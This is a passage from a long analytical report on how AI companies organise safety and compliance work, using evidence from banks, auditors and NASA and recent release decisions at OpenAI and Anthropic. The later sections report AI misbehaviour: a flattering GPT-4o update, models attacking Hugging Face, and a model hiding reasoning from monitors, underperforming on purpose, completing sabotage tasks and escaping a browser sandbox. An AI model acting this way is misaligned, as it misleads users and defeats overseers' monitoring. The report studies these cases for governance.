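The fear that experts will lose their jobs once their knowledge is in the system gained some support in October. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product, told staff that Meta needed fewer people in some areas because a "more consistent and automated process" had produced more accurate and reliable results. The cuts came with a merger in which several privacy and regulatory teams would form one Regulatory Compliance Program office, run from London, according to an account Radical Compliance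 pieced together from press reports. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk managers among the roles affected.

Radical Compliance, a blog for compliance professionals, was not alarmed. Meta had hired heavily, laid people off and hired again, and nearly doubled its revenue between 2020 and 2024. After such chaotic growth, it could well have had manual procedures it no longer needed. The merger in October also can't have caused the automation, which began in the spring. Teams may become easier to merge once their work is routine.

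AI developers face the same temptation because their release cycles are getting shorter, and no company can hand-test every small update. Developers can automate known attacks and keep people for the rest. A high pass rate is reassuring only if someone has recently tried hard to lower it, so two signs of trouble are a list of attacks that hasn't changed since the last model and red-teamers who need permission to try anything outside the plan.

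### Designs between merging and separation

A company can address most of these objections without returning to teams that never talk to each other. It can keep staff under separate managers, give all the teams one set of records, or require several people to approve a release. The company can combine these designs, and each helps with different objections.

| Objection | Separate staff and superiors | Shared records | Joint sign-off |
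|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers soften findings | Meets most of it, since lawyers don't control the author's pay | Meets it if the register keeps the original wording | Helps if the head of safety writes a separate statement |
| Dangers without a law lose staff | Helps, though executives can still cut the safety budget | Helps a little by keeping such findings visible | Helps only if someone must sign for these dangers |
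| Nobody objects | Helps a little, since objecting to another department is easier than objecting to one's own boss | Helps if the register includes objections | Makes it worse, unless each person signs a different statement |
| Review becomes routine | Helps if red-teamers choose their own methods | Doesn't help, and rigid forms can make it worse | Doesn't help |

Giving the teams separate superiors is the most effective answer to the first objection, but on its own it brings back the lost findings and unassigned work of siloed governance. A shared register addresses both problems, and a company can introduce one in weeks. Its supporters tend to overlook that a complete record of a model's faults is also convenient for an investigator to demand, so the company's lawyers will want more control over what goes into it. The company has to decide before the first subpoena that the register will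 contain facts and not legal advice.

No design in the table is enough by itself to keep red-teaming from becoming routine. Red-teamers also need time to try unplanned attacks and a manager who doesn't mind when most of those attacks fail.

A small company may not have enough people to put safety and compliance under separate leaders. If one person has to lead both, the register and the separate statements matter more, and someone outside the function should periodically read the original findings. The company should still avoid giving the combined job to its general counsel, who would have to defend the company against those findings.

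With all three designs in place, the executive deciding whether to release the chemistry model would see the disagreements about it intact. The red-teamers enter the three successful attacks in the register on Monday, in their own words. A lawyer reads the entry on Tuesday and writes a confidential memo on liability. By Thursday the compliance officer has signed a statement that the promised tests took place and that the framework sets no limit on failures. The head of safety has signed another, stating that one leaked answer is a working procedure and that only vetted customers should get the model. Both statements are true, and the executive has to read them together.

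## Whom the function should report to: evidence from banking, auditing and aerospace

A head of safety who signs a statement criticizing one of the company's AI models has to consider the consequences for her budget and her job, both of which depend on whom she reports to. The best evidence on reporting lines comes from banks, internal auditors and NASA. It supports not letting the people whose work the safety team checks control the team's budget. The evidence is much less clear on whether reporting to the board is better than reporting to the chief executive, and in one experiment auditors gave milder ratings when a board committee would receive them.

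### What a reporting line controls

A superior has four kinds of power over a team, and each affects the team's work differently:

- The budget mostly affects what the team finds. Red-teamers with money for two weeks of attacks will find less than red-teamers with money for six. At an AI company the budget includes computing power, so if the head of research hands it out, a long safety test competes with the next training run.
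- Pay and promotion mostly affect what people say. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date may describe 3 successful attacks out of 200 as "limited residual exposure".
- The power to dismiss affects how long someone keeps objecting. Most people will raise a concern once, but few will raise it a third time with a boss who can fire them.
- Hearing a finding first affects what the company does about it. An executive who wants the launch to go ahead can order a retest or send the report back for clarification. The board then learns of the problem after the release, although nobody has lied to it.

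One person doesn't have to hold all four powers. The board could set the head of safety's budget while the chief executive gives her instructions and the research team provides her office space. Organisation charts usually show a single reporting line for each team, so they rarely show who holds which power.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether US banks did better between July 2007 and December 2008 if their chief risk officer reported to the board of directors. The study had data on 372 banks but analysed reporting lines for only 85, most of them large.

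A study of 85 banks found that, after adjusting for size, capital and other differences, shares in banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 to 33 percentage points more than shares in the comparison banks, depending on the calculation. Shares in banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 to 37 points less. On average, $100 of shares in one of the 85 banks fell to about $74. Using the smallest estimates, the same shares would have ended at about $98 if the risk officer reported to the board and $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive.

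Those are very large effects for a reporting line, and they rest on few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. It is also hard to see why reporting to the chief executive would cost shareholders more than a quarter of their money. Before the crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief. Moving that person up to the chief executive should have increased their influence. The six banks probably differed from the others in some way that the data didn't capture, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical method to rule this out.

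Two of their other results may be more useful for designing a governance function. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no measurable difference to share returns. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns than banks without one, unless the committee met often. They estimated that a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, but the average committee met four times.

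Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the risk officer's standing instead of the reporting line. They studied 72 large listed bank groups, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007, and gave each a yearly score that combined six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
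- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across all the banks and years. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its average fall on those days was about 13% smaller the next year, equivalent to a drop from 4.7% to roughly 4.1%. Comparing banks with one another, instead of with their own past, gave a difference of only about 5%.

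Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. In ordinary years the score made no difference to share returns, and Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's performance in good times. Shareholders therefore had little reason to ask for a powerful risk officer before the crisis.

### Careful companies may choose strong risk officers

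Neither study can fully separate the effect of a strong risk officer from the effect of being the kind of bank that appoints one. In a hypothetical group of 100 careful and 100 reckless banks, a crisis causes 10% of the careful banks and 40% of the reckless ones to fail, regardless of reporting line. If the risk officer reports to the board at 60 of the careful banks and 20 of the reckless ones, 14 of those 80 banks will fail (17.5%), compared with 36 of the other 120 (30%). Reporting to the board would appear to reduce failures by about two fifths even though it had no effect.

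A simple comparison between banks can also understate what a risk officer achieves, if banks that plan to take large risks hire strong risk officers to control them. To see whether this pattern was the more common one, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at banks whose shares had fallen hardest on their worst days in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis. In later years, those banks had weaker risk management than others and didn't improve it any faster. Some banks evidently took more risk and also invested less in controlling it, so the comparison probably overstates a risk officer's effect.

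Comparing each bank with its own past rules out permanent differences in culture between banks as an explanation, so the 13% figure deserves more weight than the much larger effects in the other study. It doesn't rule out temporary changes, since a cautious new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this too and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they consider the two explanations very difficult to tell apart.

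Selection matters more to someone choosing a reporting line, who needs to know what the line causes, than to an outsider judging a company. The outsider can treat a strong reporting line as a sign of a careful company even if the line itself has no effect, but only until careless companies copy it. Banks did copy the chief risk officer role. In the sample, 40% of bank groups had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis.

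### Auditors who gave the board milder ratings

Experiments largely avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides who reports to whom. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud. Some reported to management and others directly to the audit committee, the part of a board that oversees a company's accounts and audits. Those who reported to the committee rated the risk lower, although one would expect franker ratings from them, since companies use that arrangement to make auditors more independent. The auditors felt more personally threatened by having to report a high risk to the committee than to management.

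This makes more sense from the auditor's position. If she sends a high rating to management, they can work on the problem together, but sending it to the board can look like an accusation against managers she will see at work the next day.

Later experiments had mixed results. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, asked 79 experienced auditors to assess a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. When auditors worked in a department that the company used as a training ground for future managers, those who reported to management moved their risk ratings towards management's view. Without the prospect of a management job, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. The auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management,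 which the researchers had not expected.

In a survey experiment in the United States and India, Chacko (2020), *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found that auditors on a short posting judged fraud and control risks about as strictly as career auditors did. It didn't matter whether they reported to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. Auditors are also not always lenient toward the board, and in some conditions have rated control risks higher when their chief reported to the audit committee.

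Problems with senior leadership may be hard to report, whoever the function reports to. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), auditors were less likely to classify a problem as a material weakness, a very serious grade, if it concerned the "tone at the top" than if it concerned a particular process. An AI safety team might likewise find it easier to report a faulty filter than a chief executive who ignores test results.

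None of the auditors in these experiments risked a real job, so the studies may understate how much fear matters at work. Assessing fraud also differs from testing a model, because a successful attack leaves a log that anyone can read. But someone still has to judge how serious the attack is, and a nervous tester can play it down.

A company can make it harder to soften a report's findings by having the tester record the severity before anyone decides who will read the report, and by sending the same text to the chief executive and the board on the same day. It should not assume that reporting to the board produces frank reports just because outsiders trust that arrangement more. In *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions*, 84 business students standing in for small investors found a company's disclosures more credible when the head of audit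 reported to the audit committee and the chief executive than when they reported only to the chief financial officer. The students had no way of knowing whether the auditors were franker.

### The safety staff that shuttle managers paid for

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

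Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. A team of engineers with the right expertise assessed the damage during the flight, but managers decided they didn't need photographs of the shuttle in orbit. The team had a vague assignment and little direct contact with the managers running the mission, which the Board considered the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

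NASA also had safety staff whose job was to challenge such decisions, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money. Each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety office at its space centre, so a manager under pressure to save money could buy less. The shuttle programme's manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. Safety staff also lacked the means to run detailed analyses themselves. They could approve the programme's work or argue against it in a committee where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

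The Board also objected to a post that combined four roles. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. He ran the safety review before each launch for headquarters while also advising the programme, so he had to independently assess his own activities. A merged governance function could easily create a similar post.

After the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office, independent of the programmes, whose head would report directly to the administrator and have direct authority over safety agency-wide. NASA set up an office at headquarters that July, but its head never got that authority, and safety work across the agency still relied on programmes and space centres for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for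 Congress, called for safety work to be funded centrally. NASA had not made that change when *Columbia* was lost.

NASA had thus changed its reporting lines but not who controlled the budget, and the old weakness remained for 17 years. This evidence comes from only one agency, and the investigators already knew about the accident when they looked for its causes. But auditors and expert panels had described the funding problem long before 2003, so the Board's finding did not depend only on hindsight.

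The Board proposed instead that an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, set the shuttle's engineering standards. According to the text that Spaceflight Now reproduced, only this authority could grant exceptions to the standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. A separate safety organisation would oversee safety at every level. Board member Stephen Turcotte stated the principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (reported by Warwick for FlightGlobal).

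If the chemistry model's safety framework allows attacks to succeed 1% of the time and the red-teamers succeed 1.5% of the time, the equivalent question is who may grant an exception. If the product lead can, the limit has little force when a launch is late.

The Board based its proposal partly on organisations with good records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its technical authority controlled safety requirements and was funded separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had no schedule or cost pressure. Of the launches it checked, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

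Those comparisons have the same selection problem as the bank studies. Military and commercial launches differ in their rockets, budgets and customers, so the checks may account for only part of the gap. The Board also chose successful organisations and looked for what they had in common, but did not look for organisations that had failed despite having an independent authority.

### Effective challenge

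From 2011, American bank supervisors expected banks to put their models through "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can get a model changed. NASA's safety staff couldn't provide this kind of review. The banks' models are quantitative methods for turning data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts how many borrowers will default.

The 2011 guidance tied effective challenge to incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer needs all three: a reason to object, the skill to see what is wrong, and enough standing for the objection to matter. A skilled red-teamer whose bonus depends on the launch lacks the incentive, a lawyer with a veto may lack the competence, and an outside expert whose report nobody has to answer lacks the influence.

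Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers need suitable expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and standing and influence in the organisation. This definition keeps competence and influence but replaces incentives with independence. Incentives are arguably the more useful criterion for an AI company, because a reviewer who moves to a separate department can still have a bonus tied to launches.

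The new guidance also has less force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, though they plan to ask for information on how banks use them. An AI company can still use the three conditions to examine its own arrangements, but it shouldn't present them as a standard that bank regulators currently enforce for AI.

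### What carries over to AI companies

Both bank studies measure success largely by what happened to shareholders, who lose money when a bank's risks go wrong. Many of the people the chemistry model could harm will never have heard of the company that made it. A board that protects shareholders well might still accept a danger to outsiders, particularly if a competitor is about to launch.

Even bank boards didn't always protect their own shareholders. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and in some calculations did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed for risks that seemed profitable at the time. Reporting to an AI company's board will therefore help people outside the company only if the directors care about harm to those people and meet often enough to act on the reports.

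Safety staff also need expertise, and the people who understand a new AI model best are often those who trained it. A safety team in a distant department could end up like NASA's safety staff, arguing with people who have better data and more computing power. Working near the researchers, as OpenAI's safety teams now do, helps and doesn't require them to share a boss. The Navy combined technical knowledge with separate funding. An AI company could do the same by letting safety staff follow a model through training while someone outside research sets their pay.

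AI companies also get less feedback than banks do. The financial crisis showed within 18 months which banks had taken too much risk. An AI company may release ten models without a disaster and conclude that its arrangements work, just as shuttle managers became less worried about foam strikes each time a damaged shuttle landed safely. So the company can't judge its reporting line by waiting for results.

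On this evidence, the budget deserves the most attention. The board could approve the governance function's money and computing power for a full year, so that no research or product head can cut them during a dispute over a launch. It could also require its own consent before anyone dismisses the head of the function or reduces her pay. The chief executive can still manage her from day to day, because the evidence against that arrangement comes mainly from six banks, and a board that meets every two months can't decide within days whether one leaked procedure should delay a release.

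Protecting the head of the function from dismissal makes it harder to replace her if she is bad at the job. She might block harmless releases or miss dangerous ones, and a board that removed her would look as if it were punishing dissent. The Navy's reactor programme accepts this risk and appoints its director for at least eight years. That is probably too long for a field in which the technical work changes every few months. A fixed term of about three years would let the company replace a weak head without dismissing her, and would still give a good one time to object to several launches.

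## When safety findings changed releases, and when they did not

A protected budget and a secure job help a head of safety only if her findings can change what the company releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about a few decisions from 2025 and 2026 to trace a finding from its source to the launch. OpenAI launched one update despite its testers' doubts and later slowed down a much stronger model. Anthropic restricted a model to selected partners, and a letter from the White House led to the withdrawal of another. Most of the details come from the companies, which choose what to publish.

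### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how OpenAI came to release the update.

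Before a launch, experienced staff at OpenAI spend time talking to the new model, a step they call a "vibe check". Some of them said that this version "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But the standard tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the existing one.

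OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' word. It released the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it judged the model by the same kind of user rating that may have contributed to it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. If 60% of users preferred a flattering answer and it pushed one user in 500 towards a bad decision, the test would still show a clear success, and the users who were harmed might well have pressed thumbs-up too.

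OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor in its account. Holding the update back would have done little harm, because users already had a working GPT-4o. The company had released five major updates of this kind in about a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so the pressure to release it probably came from routine and good metrics.

More importantly, the testers' concern had no formal weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but no pre-launch test measured either.

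Afterwards OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on testers' judgement if necessary and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers and announce small updates publicly. The first promise would have reversed the April decision if staff had applied it. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because few people would hear about a personality update that was cancelled before release.

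### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of very strong abilities during training, which worried Anthropic. The company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had held such a review, according to its *System Card* (2026). Staff got access on 24 February.

Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software,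 for cybersecurity work only.

The decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on how the model changes the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model, so the policy alone would have allowed Anthropic to go ahead.

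*Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for not making cyberattacks a major category in the policy when it already knew about this model. It also considers the kinder explanation that Anthropic deliberately left the subject to its partner programme. Either way, the voluntary policy does not oblige the company to show the same restraint next time. The separate compliance framework does cover cyber offence, but the footnote leaves open whether the framework played any part.

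It is also surprising that Anthropic was unilaterally holding back its strongest model by April, because in February it had withdrawn its commitment to pause training if it could not control a model. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web.

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered a critic by listing nine choices that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Of the delay, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He was defending his own record and gave no revenue figure, but the claim is plausible because leads in this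 field are short. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

How much safety the company gained is less certain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had reached the model within about two weeks of the announcement by guessing its online location. Schneier on Security welcomed the attempt to warn software makers first but complained that the public had seen only selected successes. Anthropic had not said, for example, how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company was being careful, exaggerating its product's power, or both.

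### The White House and Fable 5

Anthropic opened Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public in June, but it was soon offline again. This time another company, Amazon, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get the model past its safeguards, and the matter reached the White House.

At about 5:30 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the White House told Anthropic in a letter that its Fable and Mythos models would come under export controls. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls would have shut out even foreign nationals inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. Amodei and other officials argued that the alleged jailbreak was relatively simple.

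Anthropic had its models back by early July, though it was still unclear when allied countries would get them, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Every user had lost access within about four and a half hours because of a finding that the company disputed. No safety team inside an AI company is known to have done anything comparable. The government's power made the removal this fast, so the speed is not evidence for or against the finding.

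### OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI missed a warning before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An internal team saw models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar that cites OpenAI's report. The finding could not change any decisions because it never reached the people who could make them.

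The company reacted very differently in August to test results for its next model, Astra. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

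- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Reports of a "paused training run" can easily run together three interruptions:

- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure the systems it trained on.
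- From 7 August, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August.
- It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The larger runs it delayed in this way were for future versions of Astra, so they did not have to finish before the September release.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the two-week pause to the attack. Only the restrictions of 7 August clearly followed from the cyber assessment.

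By 1 September the company was sure enough to call Astra its first "Critical" model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen that material in training, staff built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

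OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In tests with known tricks for getting around refusals, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters and monitoring for the requests the model did not refuse. The company had not announced a release date in August, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 27 days were a delay.

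OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expected to list on the stock market and wanted to overtake Anthropic among business customers. OpenAI said the new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also faced pressure from the government. Its previous model, GPT-5.6, had been on hold in early July during talks about its release, and the Trump administration was drawing up a process for evaluating models before launch. According to Axios, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra.

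Another finding about Astra did not delay its release, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that this had become harder. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

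OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model could hide its intentions. Its reasons were that it mostly saw this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall than its predecessor. In one test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But a model that can hide its intentions may also be better at behaving well when it suspects a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

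### What separates the cases

The table compares these findings and adds GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the dispute over California's SB 53. Astra appears twice because OpenAI treated the two findings about it differently.

| Finding | Threshold written in advance | Measurable result | Legal or government pressure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update feels "off" (April 2025) | None for sycophancy | No; the available numbers favoured launch | None known | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
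| GPT-5.3-Codex might work autonomously for long periods (February 2026) | Yes, with disputed wording | No definitive test | SB 53 in force | Released |
| Mythos Preview can attack major software (April 2026) | None in the policy that applied | Yes | None known to have affected it | Restricted to partners |
| Fable 5 has a reported jailbreak (June 2026) | Not the deciding factor | Disputed | Export controls | Withdrawn within hours |
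| Astra may be "Critical" for cyber (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Government kept informed | Slowed, then released with limits |
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor (September 2026) | None mentioned | Yes | None known | Released, with the finding published |

The reporting line explains very little here, and both decisions went against what it would suggest. Altman still oversaw OpenAI's safety teams directly when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. By August 2026 those teams were within research under a vice president, which looks like a weaker position, but the cyber findings still slowed Astra. The Hugging Face attack happened between the two decisions and may have mattered more than the reporting line.

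How much a company stood to lose by waiting doesn't explain the pattern either. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update when it had little to lose by postponing it, while Anthropic held back Mythos and may have given up months of its lead.

Whether a finding was measurable better explains which releases changed. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model after it had produced working attacks, which a sceptical executive can ask an expert to inspect. The GPT-4o testers could report only an impression. But OpenAI released Astra even though it had measured the decline in monitorability, so a measurement is not enough unless someone has decided what the company should do in response.

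A written threshold can settle that in advance, along with who has the burden of proof. The GPT-4o testers had to show that something was wrong, and they couldn't. With Astra, OpenAI imposed restrictions because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic had similarly given Claude Opus 4 its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

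A threshold changes a release only if the company resolves doubt in favour of caution. When OpenAI could not measure GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy definitively, it concluded that the safeguards did not apply. Six months later, it treated doubt about Astra as a reason to restrict that model, although the framework had not changed, as far as is publicly known.

Mythos is the main counterexample, because Anthropic held it back although no threshold in its policy required it to. The most likely explanation is its leaders' views, though the evidence for this comes mostly from Amodei. His strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says this works only if Anthropic stays at the frontier. That belief can justify delaying a release when Anthropic is ahead, even if it loses part of its lead, but it becomes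 an argument against delay once the lead is gone. Mythos therefore may not show what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

Legal pressure worked quickly when the government directed it at a particular product, as with Fable 5, but it was weak when it depended on how the company interpreted its own promise, as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The type of danger may matter as much as any of this. Every model in the table that a company voluntarily held back was good at cyberattacks, which are easy to demonstrate and already worry governments. Because defenders could use the same skills, both companies also had a middle option between launching and cancelling, which was a restricted release. A finding that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated has none of these advantages. Safety staff working on such problems have little reason to expect the treatment Astra got unless the company has written down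 beforehand what would count as too much.

Measurement is also getting harder. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of the company's most concrete tests, so staff had to rely on noisy trends and colleagues' impressions. Late in the evaluation, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. If this continues, more findings will resemble the one about GPT-4o, where experienced people thought something was wrong but had no measurement to prove it.

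### Decisions that outsiders never see

These cases are few and unrepresentative. A company has good reason to announce that it held back a powerful model, since this advertises both its caution and the model. It usually admits a bad launch only after users have noticed. The public does not learn about findings that developers fix early or warnings that executives ignore without consequence.

Outsiders can't tell from public cases alone how often safety findings change a company's products. Suppose safety staff raise 20 serious concerns in a year. Executives publicly delay one launch because of a concern and overrule four other concerns, one of which becomes a scandal. If developers quietly fix the remaining 15, safety findings changed the product in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. If everyone drops those 15, the figure is 5%. Outsiders see one delay and one scandal in either case.

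Outsiders sometimes learn part of a release decision that a company has not explained. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi suggested in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic might have built the model for specialised internal work, or might consider it too dangerous to release or too helpful to competitors. These explanations are guesses, and they imply very different things about how much influence the safety staff have.

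AI companies now make some important decisions before any public release. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos took place before wide internal use. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use of Astra, followed by a period of restricted access before more staff could use it for programming. As in the Medicare case, a review triggered by a proposed launch would have come too late.

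### What departing staff have said

Former safety team members can describe decisions the company would not publish. They may also be angry or have seen only part of what happened, so their statements are best treated as testimony.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and only about 16 were left. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He also said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments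 had growing influence over what they could publish.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "proud of our track record" of providing capable and safe systems and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Goldman also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the fears about AGI exaggerated. If they are right, a shrinking team would be less of a loss.

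Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left, and that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes when, in his view, Altman and Brockman consolidated their power. His headcount is the firmest part of his testimony, but some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. In these statements, neither he nor Leike identified a finding that should have stopped a particular release. The statements are evidence about the company's priorities in 2024, but they can't establish how OpenAI made any of the decisions in the table.

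Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, criticized the company more gently when he left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Like Kokotajlo, he objected to limits on publishing, though he thought some were reasonable. In his farewell message he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. If he was right, staff keep some concerns to themselves, and a new reporting line would not necessarily change that.

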